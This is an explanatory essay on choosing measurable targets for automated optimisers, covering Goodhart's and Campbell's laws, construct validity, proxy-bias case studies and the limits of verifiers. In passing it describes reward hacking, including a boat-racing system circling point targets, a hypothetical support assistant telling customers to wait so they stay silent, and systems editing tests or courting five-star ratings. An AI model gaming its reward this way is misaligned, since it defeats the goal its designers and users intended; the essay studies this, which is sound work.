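# Choosing and instrumenting outcomes that a machine optimiser can verify

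## Goals, targets and what a machine can observe

Choosing an outcome for a machine optimiser means deciding which recorded number an automated system should try to raise. The choice comes up wherever software adjusts its behaviour based on results. For example, a shop's website keeps whichever page layout sells more, and developers train a language model on answers they have scored. People want a purchase that the buyer does not regret, or an answer that is correct and useful, but the software works on a number that may track what they want closely, loosely or hardly at all. The problem is older than computers. Economists and psychologists studied it in suppliers, schools, factories and banks, and much of their vocabulary also applies to machines.

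Six terms name the parts of the problem.

- An optimiser is any system that changes its behaviour to raise a recorded number. A music app that reshuffles its home page and keeps the arrangement with the most plays is an optimiser.
- A goal is the result that people actually want, whether or not anything records it: waking up rested, for instance.
- A target is the recorded quantity that people set the optimiser to raise or lower, such as the fuel consumption figure that a hybrid car's control software works to bring down.
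- A proxy is a target that stands in for a goal it does not measure directly. Hours in bed, as a wristband logs them, are a proxy for being rested.
- A verifier is a procedure that takes a result and returns pass, fail or a score. A crossword app has one, which marks the finished grid right or wrong.
- Instrumentation is the code and procedures that record events so that someone can compute an outcome from them. A supermarket till that stores the price and time of every item it scans is instrumentation.

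### The event, the record and the score

Turning a goal into a number takes two steps, recording what happened and then scoring the record. When a parcel is sent, the goal is for it to reach the person who ordered it. The record is a courier's scan, with a time, a location and perhaps a photograph of a doorstep. The score may use only part of that record. For example, a program might return "on time" if a scan exists from before six o'clock and "late" if none does.

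Things go wrong at both steps. A parcel can arrive without a scan because the courier's handset has a flat battery, and a scan can exist without an arrival because the courier scanned every parcel in the van at five to six. The photograph may show the wrong door, but this evidence of failure doesn't affect the score, because the scoring rule uses only the time. More instrumentation would help with the flat battery but not with the photograph, which the firm already has. The firm could use an image model to score the photograph, but the score would then include the model's mistakes as well as the courier's.

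### What the parties can see and what a court can check

Economists met the same problem in studying contracts, in which a principal (a buyer, an employer) ties the pay of an agent (a supplier, a worker) to results. A complete contract would fix the payment for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons people routinely fail to write one. Nobody can think of every contingency, and drafting costs money. Some circumstances are unobservable, and others are observable to the parties but too costly for an enforcer to verify. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* treats those last two as separate problems. Hidden actions create what economists call moral hazard, while actions or states that nobody can describe and prove to a third party, such as a court, make the contract incomplete.

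*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, makes the distinction exact with the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. The plant wants to give the mine's manager a reason to cut costs. It could pay her p + (1 − λ)c, where c is her cost of supplying the coal, p is a fixed sum and λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. After paying the cost, she keeps p − λc, so every pound she saves earns her λ pounds. The scheme works if a court can verify c. If c is "merely observable", the plant and the mine both know the figure but neither can prove it, so the manager does best by overstating it.

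Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published a way round this in 1999. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true cost is £40 a tonne and the manager announces £60. The plant may challenge her and claim £40. She must then pay a large fine to a third party, and she is offered the chance to sell at £50, halfway between the two claims. If she sells, she reveals that her announcement was false, because nobody whose cost was £60 would sell at £50, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the challenge has failed and the plant pays a fine instead. A manager who foresees all this tells the truth from the start. In theory, two parties can therefore turn something they both observe into something a court can act on. Eighteen years after the mechanism was published, Hart knew of no contract that used one like it, and he concluded that real parties are not rational enough for it. This matters for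 machines because a customer's star rating is also a report of something observed, and recording it does not make it true.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract to a reward function, the rule that sets how much each action is worth to a learning system in each situation. The scoring program that applies this rule can then take the place of the court that enforces the contract. An outcome is verifiable to the program if the program can determine from its rule and the records it can access whether the outcome occurred. A customer and a member of staff may both know that a refund never arrived, but if the program receives no information about the refund, the refund cannot affect the score.

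A language model's reward cannot be completely specified either. The 2025 paper *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* states that a complete specification would require a reward r(x, y) correctly defined for every input x and every output y. There are far too many possible outputs for that, and even a designer with unlimited time would still have to translate human values into the function.

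Scoring programs differ from courts in several ways, the most important being that courts fill gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. The reward does not mention the vase in the robot's path, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract has the same wording walks round the vase, because law and custom add an implied term about breakages, and she expects to lose money or reputation, or to feel guilty, if she ignores it. A scoring program applies implied terms only if somebody has built them in. A court can also call witnesses after the event, whereas a program can use only what the instrumentation recorded and whatever people add later.

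Real courts do not, as a matter of law, enforce obligations on the basis of verifiable events, although economic models usually assume that they do (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2008). A program therefore resembles the court in these models more closely than a real court does.

The agents also differ. A human supplier has her own interests and needs a reason to serve the buyer's, while a machine has, in principle, only the goal its designer gives it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this, but with a major qualification. The machine pursues the reward as stated, so wherever that reward departs from what people value, its goal conflicts with the designer's, much as the interests of two contracting parties do. This is true even of quite simple machines.

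### A support assistant

The running example is an invented firm with invented figures. Its support assistant, a language model that answers customers in a chat window, handles 10,000 conversations a month. The firm wants its customers' problems solved. Its log records the messages on both sides, each handover to staff, and any later contact from the same customer, but not whether the problem was solved.

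In a typical month the assistant hands 2,000 conversations to staff and finishes 8,000 itself. In 1,600 of those 8,000, the customer writes again within seven days. In the other 6,400, or 64 per cent of the month's total, the customer does not. The log looks the same whether the problem was solved or the customer gave up, asked a neighbour or moved to a competitor. In economists' terms, this is worse than an outcome that is observable but not verifiable, because often only the customer can observe whether the problem was solved.

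A program can still compute the silent share every week without asking anyone, which makes it a tempting proxy. What happens to it next depends on the kind of optimiser the firm connects to it.

A randomised experiment uses a target to choose between versions. The firm writes new instructions for the assistant and randomly assigns 5,000 conversations to the old version and 5,000 to the new. The two groups of customers should then be alike apart from random variation, and any difference in the target beyond that variation is an effect of the instructions. Suppose 64 per cent of conversations end in silence under the old version and 66 per cent under the new. If the conversations are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone) is √(0.65 × 0.35 × 2/5,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The two-point gap is just over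 twice that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in roughly 4 comparisons out of 100. Many firms would adopt the new version on such a result. A program that does so automatically and then tests the next variant is an optimiser. The experiment measures the effect of the instructions on the silent share, but it cannot show whether the extra silence came from solved problems or from customers who gave up.

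Reinforcement learning uses a target to change the system. The assistant replies to a large number of customer messages, and the scoring program gives each reply y to a message x a reward r(x, y), say 1 if the conversation ends in silence and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make replies that scored above average more probable and those that scored below average less probable. Over many rounds the average reward rises. With this target each reward takes seven days to arrive, which is one reason developers look for quicker stand-ins. Unlike an experiment, which picks from versions that somebody wrote, reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody proposed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of point-earning targets,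 and it never finished the race. A support assistant trained on silence could likewise learn to tell customers to wait ten days before writing again. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the target in a way that does not serve the goal.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of this danger comes from monetary policy. Central banks cannot set inflation directly, so in the early 1970s several of them looked for a quantity that they could manage and that moved with inflation. They chose monetary aggregates, measures of the total money in an economy. Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker (2018), in *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*, note that Charles Goodhart and a co-author had tested in 1970 whether changes in the money supply predicted changes in output and prices, and that their initial results suggested quite a stable relationship. The British authorities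 changed their system of monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of operating the new system troublesome and at times unhappy.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account of the episode, describes how each country tended to choose the aggregate with the most stable past relationship to national income in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

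He meant it as a joke, by his own account, and based it on limited observation. The oil shock and a property boom and bust had also disturbed the economy in those years. Selection may also have played a part, since an aggregate picked for its steady record had probably been partly lucky, and that luck would have run out under any policy. The mechanism he describes is still plausible. People governed by a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities may overlook the manipulation because they want to report success.

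Later versions of the law are worded more strongly. The version that Hartmann and colleagues quote from the 1984 text drops "tend to" and has the regularity collapse. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original, which concerns a relationship between two quantities, is narrower and more useful for machines. The banks may have counted money accurately throughout, but the link between money and inflation failed. In the support case, the count of silent conversations can likewise stay accurate while its link to solved problems disappears.

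Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. His law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. This goes beyond Goodhart because the distortion affects the work itself. Campbell (2011), a reprint of his paper from the 1970s, draws on studies of Soviet industry. Factories made the heaviest nails they could when planners set output goals by weight, and the smallest when planners set them by number. Both figures had been useful summaries of a factory's output before they became goals.

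Campbell's Vietnam War example is the most relevant to verification. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large and impossible to check, so American officials replaced them with a deliberately conservative figure that could be verified, a count of the bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the count to judge individual units, and having bodies to count became a military goal in itself. Campbell connected that pressure with the massacre at My Lai. The count was more reliable than the estimates, but as a target it may have done more harm than an unreliable number would have. Campbell named the census and the cost-of-living index as relatively immune to distortion, and urged researchers to find out why.

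## Turning a goal into candidate targets

The support firm wants its customers' problems solved, but no program can score that goal as stated. Turning such a goal into a shortlist of targets takes four steps.

1. State the goal as a claim about a person or a firm that is either true or false. "The assistant gives good support" is a vague claim about software. "A week after writing to us, the customer no longer has the problem" is a claim about a customer, and it has a date.
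2. List what would differ in the world if the claim were true.
3. Find the nearest recorded trace of each difference, looking in all the firm's systems and not only the one that the optimiser runs on.
4. Judge the candidates, starting with what else could leave the same trace.

For the invented firm, the last three steps might produce the following list.

| If the customer no longer has the problem | Nearest recorded trace | What else leaves that trace |
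|---|---|---|
| She stops asking about it | No further message within seven days | She gave up, or a neighbour helped |
| She has the refund or parcel she was owed | A payment record or a courier's scan | A refund of the wrong amount, or a scan without a delivery |
| She uses the product again | A login or a new order | She needs the product for work, whatever its faults |
| She stays with the firm | A renewed subscription | The subscription renews automatically |
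| She would say that the firm had solved it | A "yes" in a survey | Politeness |

Payment records and courier scans are the most direct check on the claim, but suppose they exist for only 2,500 of the month's 10,000 conversations (all figures for this firm are invented). The survey reaches the one person who knows the answer, but perhaps only 800 customers reply, and they may be unusually pleased or angry. Silence can be recorded for every conversation the assistant finishes, but it has many other causes.

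### Construct validity

Psychologists and other social scientists have long had to judge measures of this kind. They call a concept that they cannot measure directly, such as satisfaction or health need, a construct. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure reflects its intended construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to computing and divided it into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) restates mostly as questions. All seven apply to the silent share.

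- Face validity: does the measure look plausible? Silence does, since people whose problems have gone away tend to stop writing.
- Content validity: is there a coherent understanding of the construct, and does the measure cover it? Silence leaves out whether the customer got the right refund.
- Convergent validity: does the measure agree with other measures of the same construct, such as the survey?
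- Discriminant validity: what else does the measure pick up? Silence also reflects patience and the number of rival firms.
- Predictive validity: does it predict the things it should, such as renewals?
- Hypothesis validity: does it bear out what people already know? If the assistant handles password resets better than billing disputes, the silent share should be higher for resets.
- Consequential validity: what happens when people use the measure?

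A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others, so *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats construct validity as a matter of degree that also depends on context. The silent share might be good enough for a monthly staff report but a poor reward for training a model.

### Cost as a stand-in for health need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one that is widely used. The health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The algorithm then predicted each patient's healthcare costs as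 a proxy for need.

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and it referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score by comparing patients who had received the same one. If R is the score and Y is the outcome that matters, an unbiased score satisfies

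E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

meaning that Black and White patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average. When Y was health, the equality failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent.

To see how much this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

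Cost appears to have understated how much sicker Black patients were. They had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses each, against 1.20 for White patients, or 58 per cent more, but their care cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on a Black patient than on an equally ill White one. Even equal spending could hide unequal need, because more of the spending on Black patients went on interventions such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Cost still looked like an effective proxy by some measures of predictive accuracy, so a developer who checked only how well the model predicted cost could have missed the problem.

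The silent share can fail in the same way. Suppose that 1,200 of the invented assistant's 8,000 finished conversations are with customers writing in a second language, and that customers whose problems it solves never write again. The assistant solves 70 per cent of the other 6,800 problems, or 4,760, and a third of the 2,040 customers it fails give up and don't write again either, so 5,440 conversations, or 80 per cent, end in silence. It solves only half of the second-language customers' problems, or 600, but 60 per cent of those it fails give up, so 960 conversations, also 80 per cent, end in silence. Splitting the silent share by language would show no difference between the groups. The firm would find the difference only with a separate measure of whether customers' problems had gone away, as the hospital researchers did with diagnoses and laboratory results.

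### How a lending project arrived at its target

Teams seldom choose a proxy like cost in one deliberate decision. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork in 2017 at an American e-commerce company, where one of the two researchers worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these details, known as leads, to dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

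Colleagues disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some tied it to the applicant's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they equated quality with financeability, the likelihood that a particular dealer could arrange the loan. The natural target was then whether the dealer approved the applicant. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads that year, but few dealers told it which applicants they had approved, and the rest had little reason to start.

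The analysts turned to credit scores, which strongly influence approval. CarCorp had them for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because American law barred it from obtaining exact scores without the applicant's consent. The ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. According to market research and trade lore, applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the analysts simplified the target to whether a lead's score was above 500.

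This target was hard to predict. Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on either side of the 500 line, and the models did at best slightly better than chance in that range. Free tax data did not help, and the team would have had to buy paid data to find out whether it did. The company halted the project two months later. A business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of poor credit from another. By then he was explaining the failure by the 500 line and no longer mentioned the original aim of sending dealers better leads.

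Each substitution had looked reasonable, but together they changed who could benefit. Under the dealer-decision target, an applicant with a score of 450 could still go to the dealer most likely to lend to her, but with a cutoff of 500, CarCorp might never have passed on her details. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that the first target was fairer. Learning from dealers' past decisions would reproduce any prejudice in them, whereas a fixed cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they had previously turned away. The team did not explicitly debate either effect.

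### Five criteria and five moves

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described how they had chosen a target in a past project, then worked through an invented case, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". Participants started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the result and tried again. The researchers call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things from whatever materials are at hand.

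They judged each attempt on five criteria. Validity was whether the target captured the intended concept, and predictability was whether a model could predict the target accurately. Simplicity mattered because people had to maintain the system and explain it to colleagues. The head of a data science team at an education company gave up an essay-scoring model with several targets because it made the code unreliable. Portability was whether the definition would work elsewhere, and one participant accepted coarse veterinary records for this reason, since many clinics could supply them. The last criterion was the resources required. A data scientist on a mathematics tutoring platform did not want to test pupils more, even to get better data, because testing takes time from a crowded school calendar.

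When a target fell short, participants used one or more of five moves.

- Piggybacking means adopting a target or measure from earlier work. The essay-scoring team judged its model by a standard statistic for agreement between graders on a six-point scale. The model that did best on it almost never awarded a six, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts in pursuit of a perfect score. The team switched to a measure that left some chance of one.
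- Composing combines several outcomes. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, one participant predicted each student's school grades from test scores and subtracted the prediction from the actual grades. With invented figures, a student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 scores −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic. The scores matched later dropout and graduation closely. The gap would also include the effects of illness, a part-time job or a strict teacher, however, and any of these could affect graduation too.
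- Swapping replaces one outcome with another. A participant who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and changed to kidney function. Some of the model's inputs were biomarkers closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so part of its accuracy may have been circular. The participant accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.
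- Bridging uses a cheap measure in place of an expensive one and checks it wherever both exist. The tutoring platform had reading-test results from only a few schools, so the team trained a model to predict them from pupils' behaviour in an early lesson. It then used the predictions to pick out weak readers everywhere and found that rewritten lessons helped them. (Statistical tests of such surrogates come later.)
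- Refining adjusts the definition of a target in small steps. A data scientist and a vet who needed a rule for which animals had a given disease, such as diabetes in dogs, read clinical notes, found animals that the rule misclassified and added conditions to it. They went through 20 to 30 rounds and accepted that about a tenth of the labels would be wrong.

Participants were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had fixed cut-offs for performance, and one required an AU-ROC of 0.7 before going ahead with a project. AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity, and participants relaxed their standard for it when a looser target was simpler, cheaper or easier to predict. In several projects, that standard fell over successive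 rounds. This matters because a model can predict the wrong outcome with an AU-ROC of 0.9. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that participants treated the two criteria differently because performance reduces easily to one number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

One team did stop because of a validity problem. Its model was meant to flag patients at a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results with good accuracy. Then a team member realised that doctors had ordered the test only for people who already looked ill. The clinic would have used the model on everyone, including the many patients who looked well, and no accuracy figure computed from the tested patients could show how it would perform on them. The team found no workaround and dropped the project. The team's data scientist later learned that biostatisticians have methods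 suited to this situation, which machine-learning training had not covered.

These are self-reports from a small group of mostly experienced people, recruited through the researchers' professional networks. They show that the moves occur but not how often. Less experienced teams may well use a narrower range of moves and check validity less carefully.

### Whether to define the construct first

The usual advice from measurement theory, on which Jacobs and Wallach build, is to work from the top down. For example, a researcher defines mathematical proficiency, designs a test of it, and then collects scores. Defining the concept first makes any mismatch between it and the scores easier to see, because the researcher has no scores to defend when writing the definition.

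Guerdan and colleagues reply that data scientists are rarely free to plan from the top down, because most work with records that someone else collected for another purpose. As one participant put it, "you can't create data that don't exist". The researchers doubt that enforcing top-down planning would help without much larger budgets, and they object to proposals that teams should fix the target before training any model. The team found the early-lesson measure of reading through a paper they happened to know about and by working with the data, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have planned it in advance.

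Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate the effort of defining a construct from the effort of measuring it. Collecting new test scores may take a year and need the consent of schools, but writing down what "reading ability" means takes an afternoon and no data. A team can also check each new target against the written definition. Each time CarCorp's staff substituted a target, they could have asked whether the new one still identified leads that brought dealers business. The 500 line would then have looked doubtful for any dealer willing to lend below it.

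Part of the objection still holds. Passi and Barocas argue that the staff worked out what they meant by lead quality partly by trying to predict it, rather than measuring something already defined. A definition written on the first day may therefore be wrong. Teams should be free to revise it, but they should make that decision separately from changing the target, so that they don't change the goal unknowingly because data is short. As a compatible safeguard, Guerdan and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every criterion, including validity, before the first attempt. This still allows all five moves and gives the team a reason to stop.

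### From coding activity to value in software

Some goals are reached only after a long sequence of events, each of which leaves something to measure. In software, the sequence is roughly that developers write code, merge it into the product and release a new version, and then people use that version and benefit from it. The early events are easy to count and their counts respond quickly, but an increase in one may not lead to an increase in the next.

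He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that chose an early event as its target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The firm's own measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers' idle months, showed a larger increase, a factor of 2.31.

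AI did not cause all of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to co-workers in the same month. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. The firm also did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

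The count remained a fairly good record of coding activity, and the evidence suggests that engineers did not meet the target by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer at least doubled. Output also rose when individual developers began using AI, and changed little at the date of the announcement.

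It did not capture changes in review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Engineers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but many defects never lead to a reversal, and reversals are a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7 times. The researchers did not measure what the additional code accomplished for customers.

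To find out, a firm would also have to count events later in the sequence. Suppose, with invented figures, that another company's merged pull requests double in a year, from 10,000 to 20,000, while its releases rise from 20 to 25 and its weekly users stay at 40,000. Each release then contains 800 pull requests on average, up from 500, and the extra work has not yet brought in more users. The number of users is also a proxy, because the work may have helped existing users and new versions may need time to attract people. But it is closer to the goal than the pull-request count, which would make it look as if output had doubled.

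## Sorting outcomes by how a program can check them

The support firm's candidate targets also differ in how a program would check them. A courier's scan records a physical event, a renewed subscription records something the customer did, and a "yes" in a survey records her opinion. Most outcomes that a program can score fall into one of seven classes.

| Class, with an example | What the program checks | Delay | Noise | What else affects the outcome | Can the optimised system alter the record? |
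|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers and proofs: the refund due under the price list | A match with an answer key, or each step of a proof | Seconds | Very low, apart from misread formatting | Lucky guesses, errors in the key | No, if it cannot reach the key or the checker |
| End state of a system: a refund in the firm's database | Fields in the database once the system stops | Seconds | Low | Other programs and staff using the same database | Yes, because changing the database is its job |
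| Test suites: a code change that passes its tests | Whether the software behaves as the tests require | Seconds to hours | Low, though some tests fail at random | What the test writers thought of | Yes, if it can edit the tests |
| Financial and physical records: money reaching a bank account | An entry by a bank, till, sensor or courier | Hours to years | Low for payments, higher for sensors | Prices, weather, other people's work | Seldom, if somebody else keeps the record |
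| Logged behaviour: no second message within seven days | Messages, clicks and purchases, or their absence | Seconds to months | High for any one person | Habit, patience, rival firms | Not usually the log, but it can change the behaviour |
| Stated opinion: a "yes" in a survey | A rating or an answer | Minutes to weeks | High | Mood, politeness, who replies | It can influence the person, for example by asking for five stars |
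| Graded quality: a mark for the clarity of a reply | A mark from a person or a model, often against a rubric (a list of criteria) | Seconds to days | Moderate to high | The grader's taste, the length of the reply | It writes the text that the grader reads |

One refund can produce outcomes in most of these classes. The correct amount is an exact answer, the entry in the firm's database is an end state, and the bank's record of the money reaching the customer's account is a financial record. Whether she contacts the firm again is logged behaviour, and her survey reply is an opinion. The bank's record is better evidence that she has her money back than the firm's database entry, but it takes days to arrive.

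*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a similar trade-off. When the source of a judgement is closer to the model under evaluation, the judgement takes less effort to get and arrives earlier, but it is harder to show that it reflects real performance. In the support case, the closest source is the assistant's own message, "I've issued your refund", which takes no extra effort to collect but is very weak evidence that the refund was issued.

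Some records look reassuring for years before the harm appears. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls checking of this kind "shaky" and gives two examples. Chemists synthesised thalidomide well before biologists could verify its long-term side effects, and in the years before the 2008 crash, banks sold complex bundles of debt whose safety people could not yet judge.

Formal proofs are at the other extreme. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) points out that a proof cannot pass just by sounding persuasive. The checker can still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if somebody mistranslated the problem into formal language.

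To check exact answers, a program needs an answer key. It can then mark a competition maths problem instantly, but Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking the final answer without a key is almost as hard as solving the problem. Kim calls keys and ready-made test cases privileged information. Whether a task is checkable therefore depends partly on what people have prepared, and a firm can sometimes move an outcome into a class that is easier to check by preparing more. For example, staff could work out the correct refund for 500 past complaints, and a program could then mark the assistant's answers to those complaints in seconds.

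Preparation can't make matters of opinion checkable in this way. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people disagree about the right answer to a question, no verifier that always returns the same verdict can be perfectly accurate. If 70 of 100 customers would call a reply helpful and 30 would not, a fixed verdict of "helpful" is wrong for 30 of them, and "unhelpful" is wrong for 70.

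### Wei's five properties and verifier's law

Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do. Some take far longer to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

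Obscure facts are also usually easier to check than to find online. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compared how many tool calls, such as web searches, language models needed to find an answer and to check one. Checking took fewer calls on most of the benchmarks, and the difference grew as the questions became harder.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train an AI system on.

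1. Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a program can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the score follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: the score can rank many solutions to the same problem, and not only pass or fail them.

The share of the support firm's conversations that end in silence does well only on scale, because the firm must wait seven days to measure it and customers go silent for many reasons besides a good reply. A check on the refund entry in the database has the first four properties, provided everyone agrees on what the customer was owed.

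Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He concludes that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. Google's AlphaEvolve is a clear example of this process. It proposes solutions to a single problem, scores them and builds on the best. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. The score is the size of the outer hexagon, so the task has all five of the properties Wei lists.

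Most benchmarks lack the fifth property, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei replies that averaging over many problems gives a continuous score. That works for ranking models, but it doesn't help a learning algorithm compare several attempts at one problem. Suppose the support assistant makes eight attempts at a difficult refund and all eight score 0. None is above average, so the algorithm has no basis for favouring any of them. *UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report from Tencent on a model that operates desktop software, describes leaving such groups of attempts out of training for this reason.

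### What the benchmarks can show

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that nearly every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, and that one without them would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence because the sample contains hardly any tasks that are hard to verify.

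Suppose AI systems have become equally good at 100 tasks that are easy to check and 100 that are hard to check, but researchers build popular benchmarks for 90 of the easy-to-check tasks and only 5 of the others. The record then contains 95 successes, 90 of them on easy-to-check tasks, even though ease of checking made no difference to how well the systems learned.

In practice, benchmarks strongly favour outcomes that a program can check. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 81.3 per cent of them used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7 per cent used nothing else. Only 1.8 per cent relied entirely on human ratings, and 3.1 per cent entirely on a language model as judge. Success on a task that is hard to check is also hard to notice, because the evaluation lacks the same check that training lacks.

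A better test would hold the task fixed and change the verifier. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same maths problems, giving some copies delayed or randomly corrupted marks, and test every copy against the true answers. If the law holds, the copies given delayed or corrupted marks should learn more slowly. Wei's reasoning about learning makes that result likely, and it supports the law better than the list of solved benchmarks does. Showing that the relationship is proportional would also require a unit of verifiability, which Wei does not define.

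The word "solved" can also mislead, because training on a verifier makes a system better at passing the verifier. Passing is the whole goal for the hexagon problem, but only part of the goal for most of the outcomes in the table.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking a solution is not always easier than producing one, so a general rule that checking is easier cannot explain the law. The intuition behind that rule comes largely from a class of problems called NP, which are roughly the problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Computer scientists widely believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but that claim covers only problems chosen because they are easy to check.

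Outside the class, checking an outcome can be harder than producing it. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

Defenders of the intuition reply that a buyer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If she asks for a program that halts and receives one she cannot follow, she can ask for a clearer one. She can also ask for evidence. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a claim that a program halts is easy to check if it comes with a number of steps, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. Similarly, the product of two large primes may be too hard to factor, but anyone who is also given the primes can quickly multiply them to check. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*,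 prove a precise version of the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements already supplied.

The defenders also argue from experience that reviewing a scientific paper takes less time than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Sceptics answer that these checks are easy only because nobody expects them to catch everything. Checking is hardest when the producer may be trying to deceive the checker. A claim that software has no security holes must hold for every possible input, because an attacker needs only one that works.

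People can usually confirm a security hole quickly once somebody points it out, so one AI system could search for faults in another's work and people could judge its reports. This would help, but confirming each reported hole does not show that none remain. Sceptics add that people would not notice the errors that fool them, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such errors are rare.

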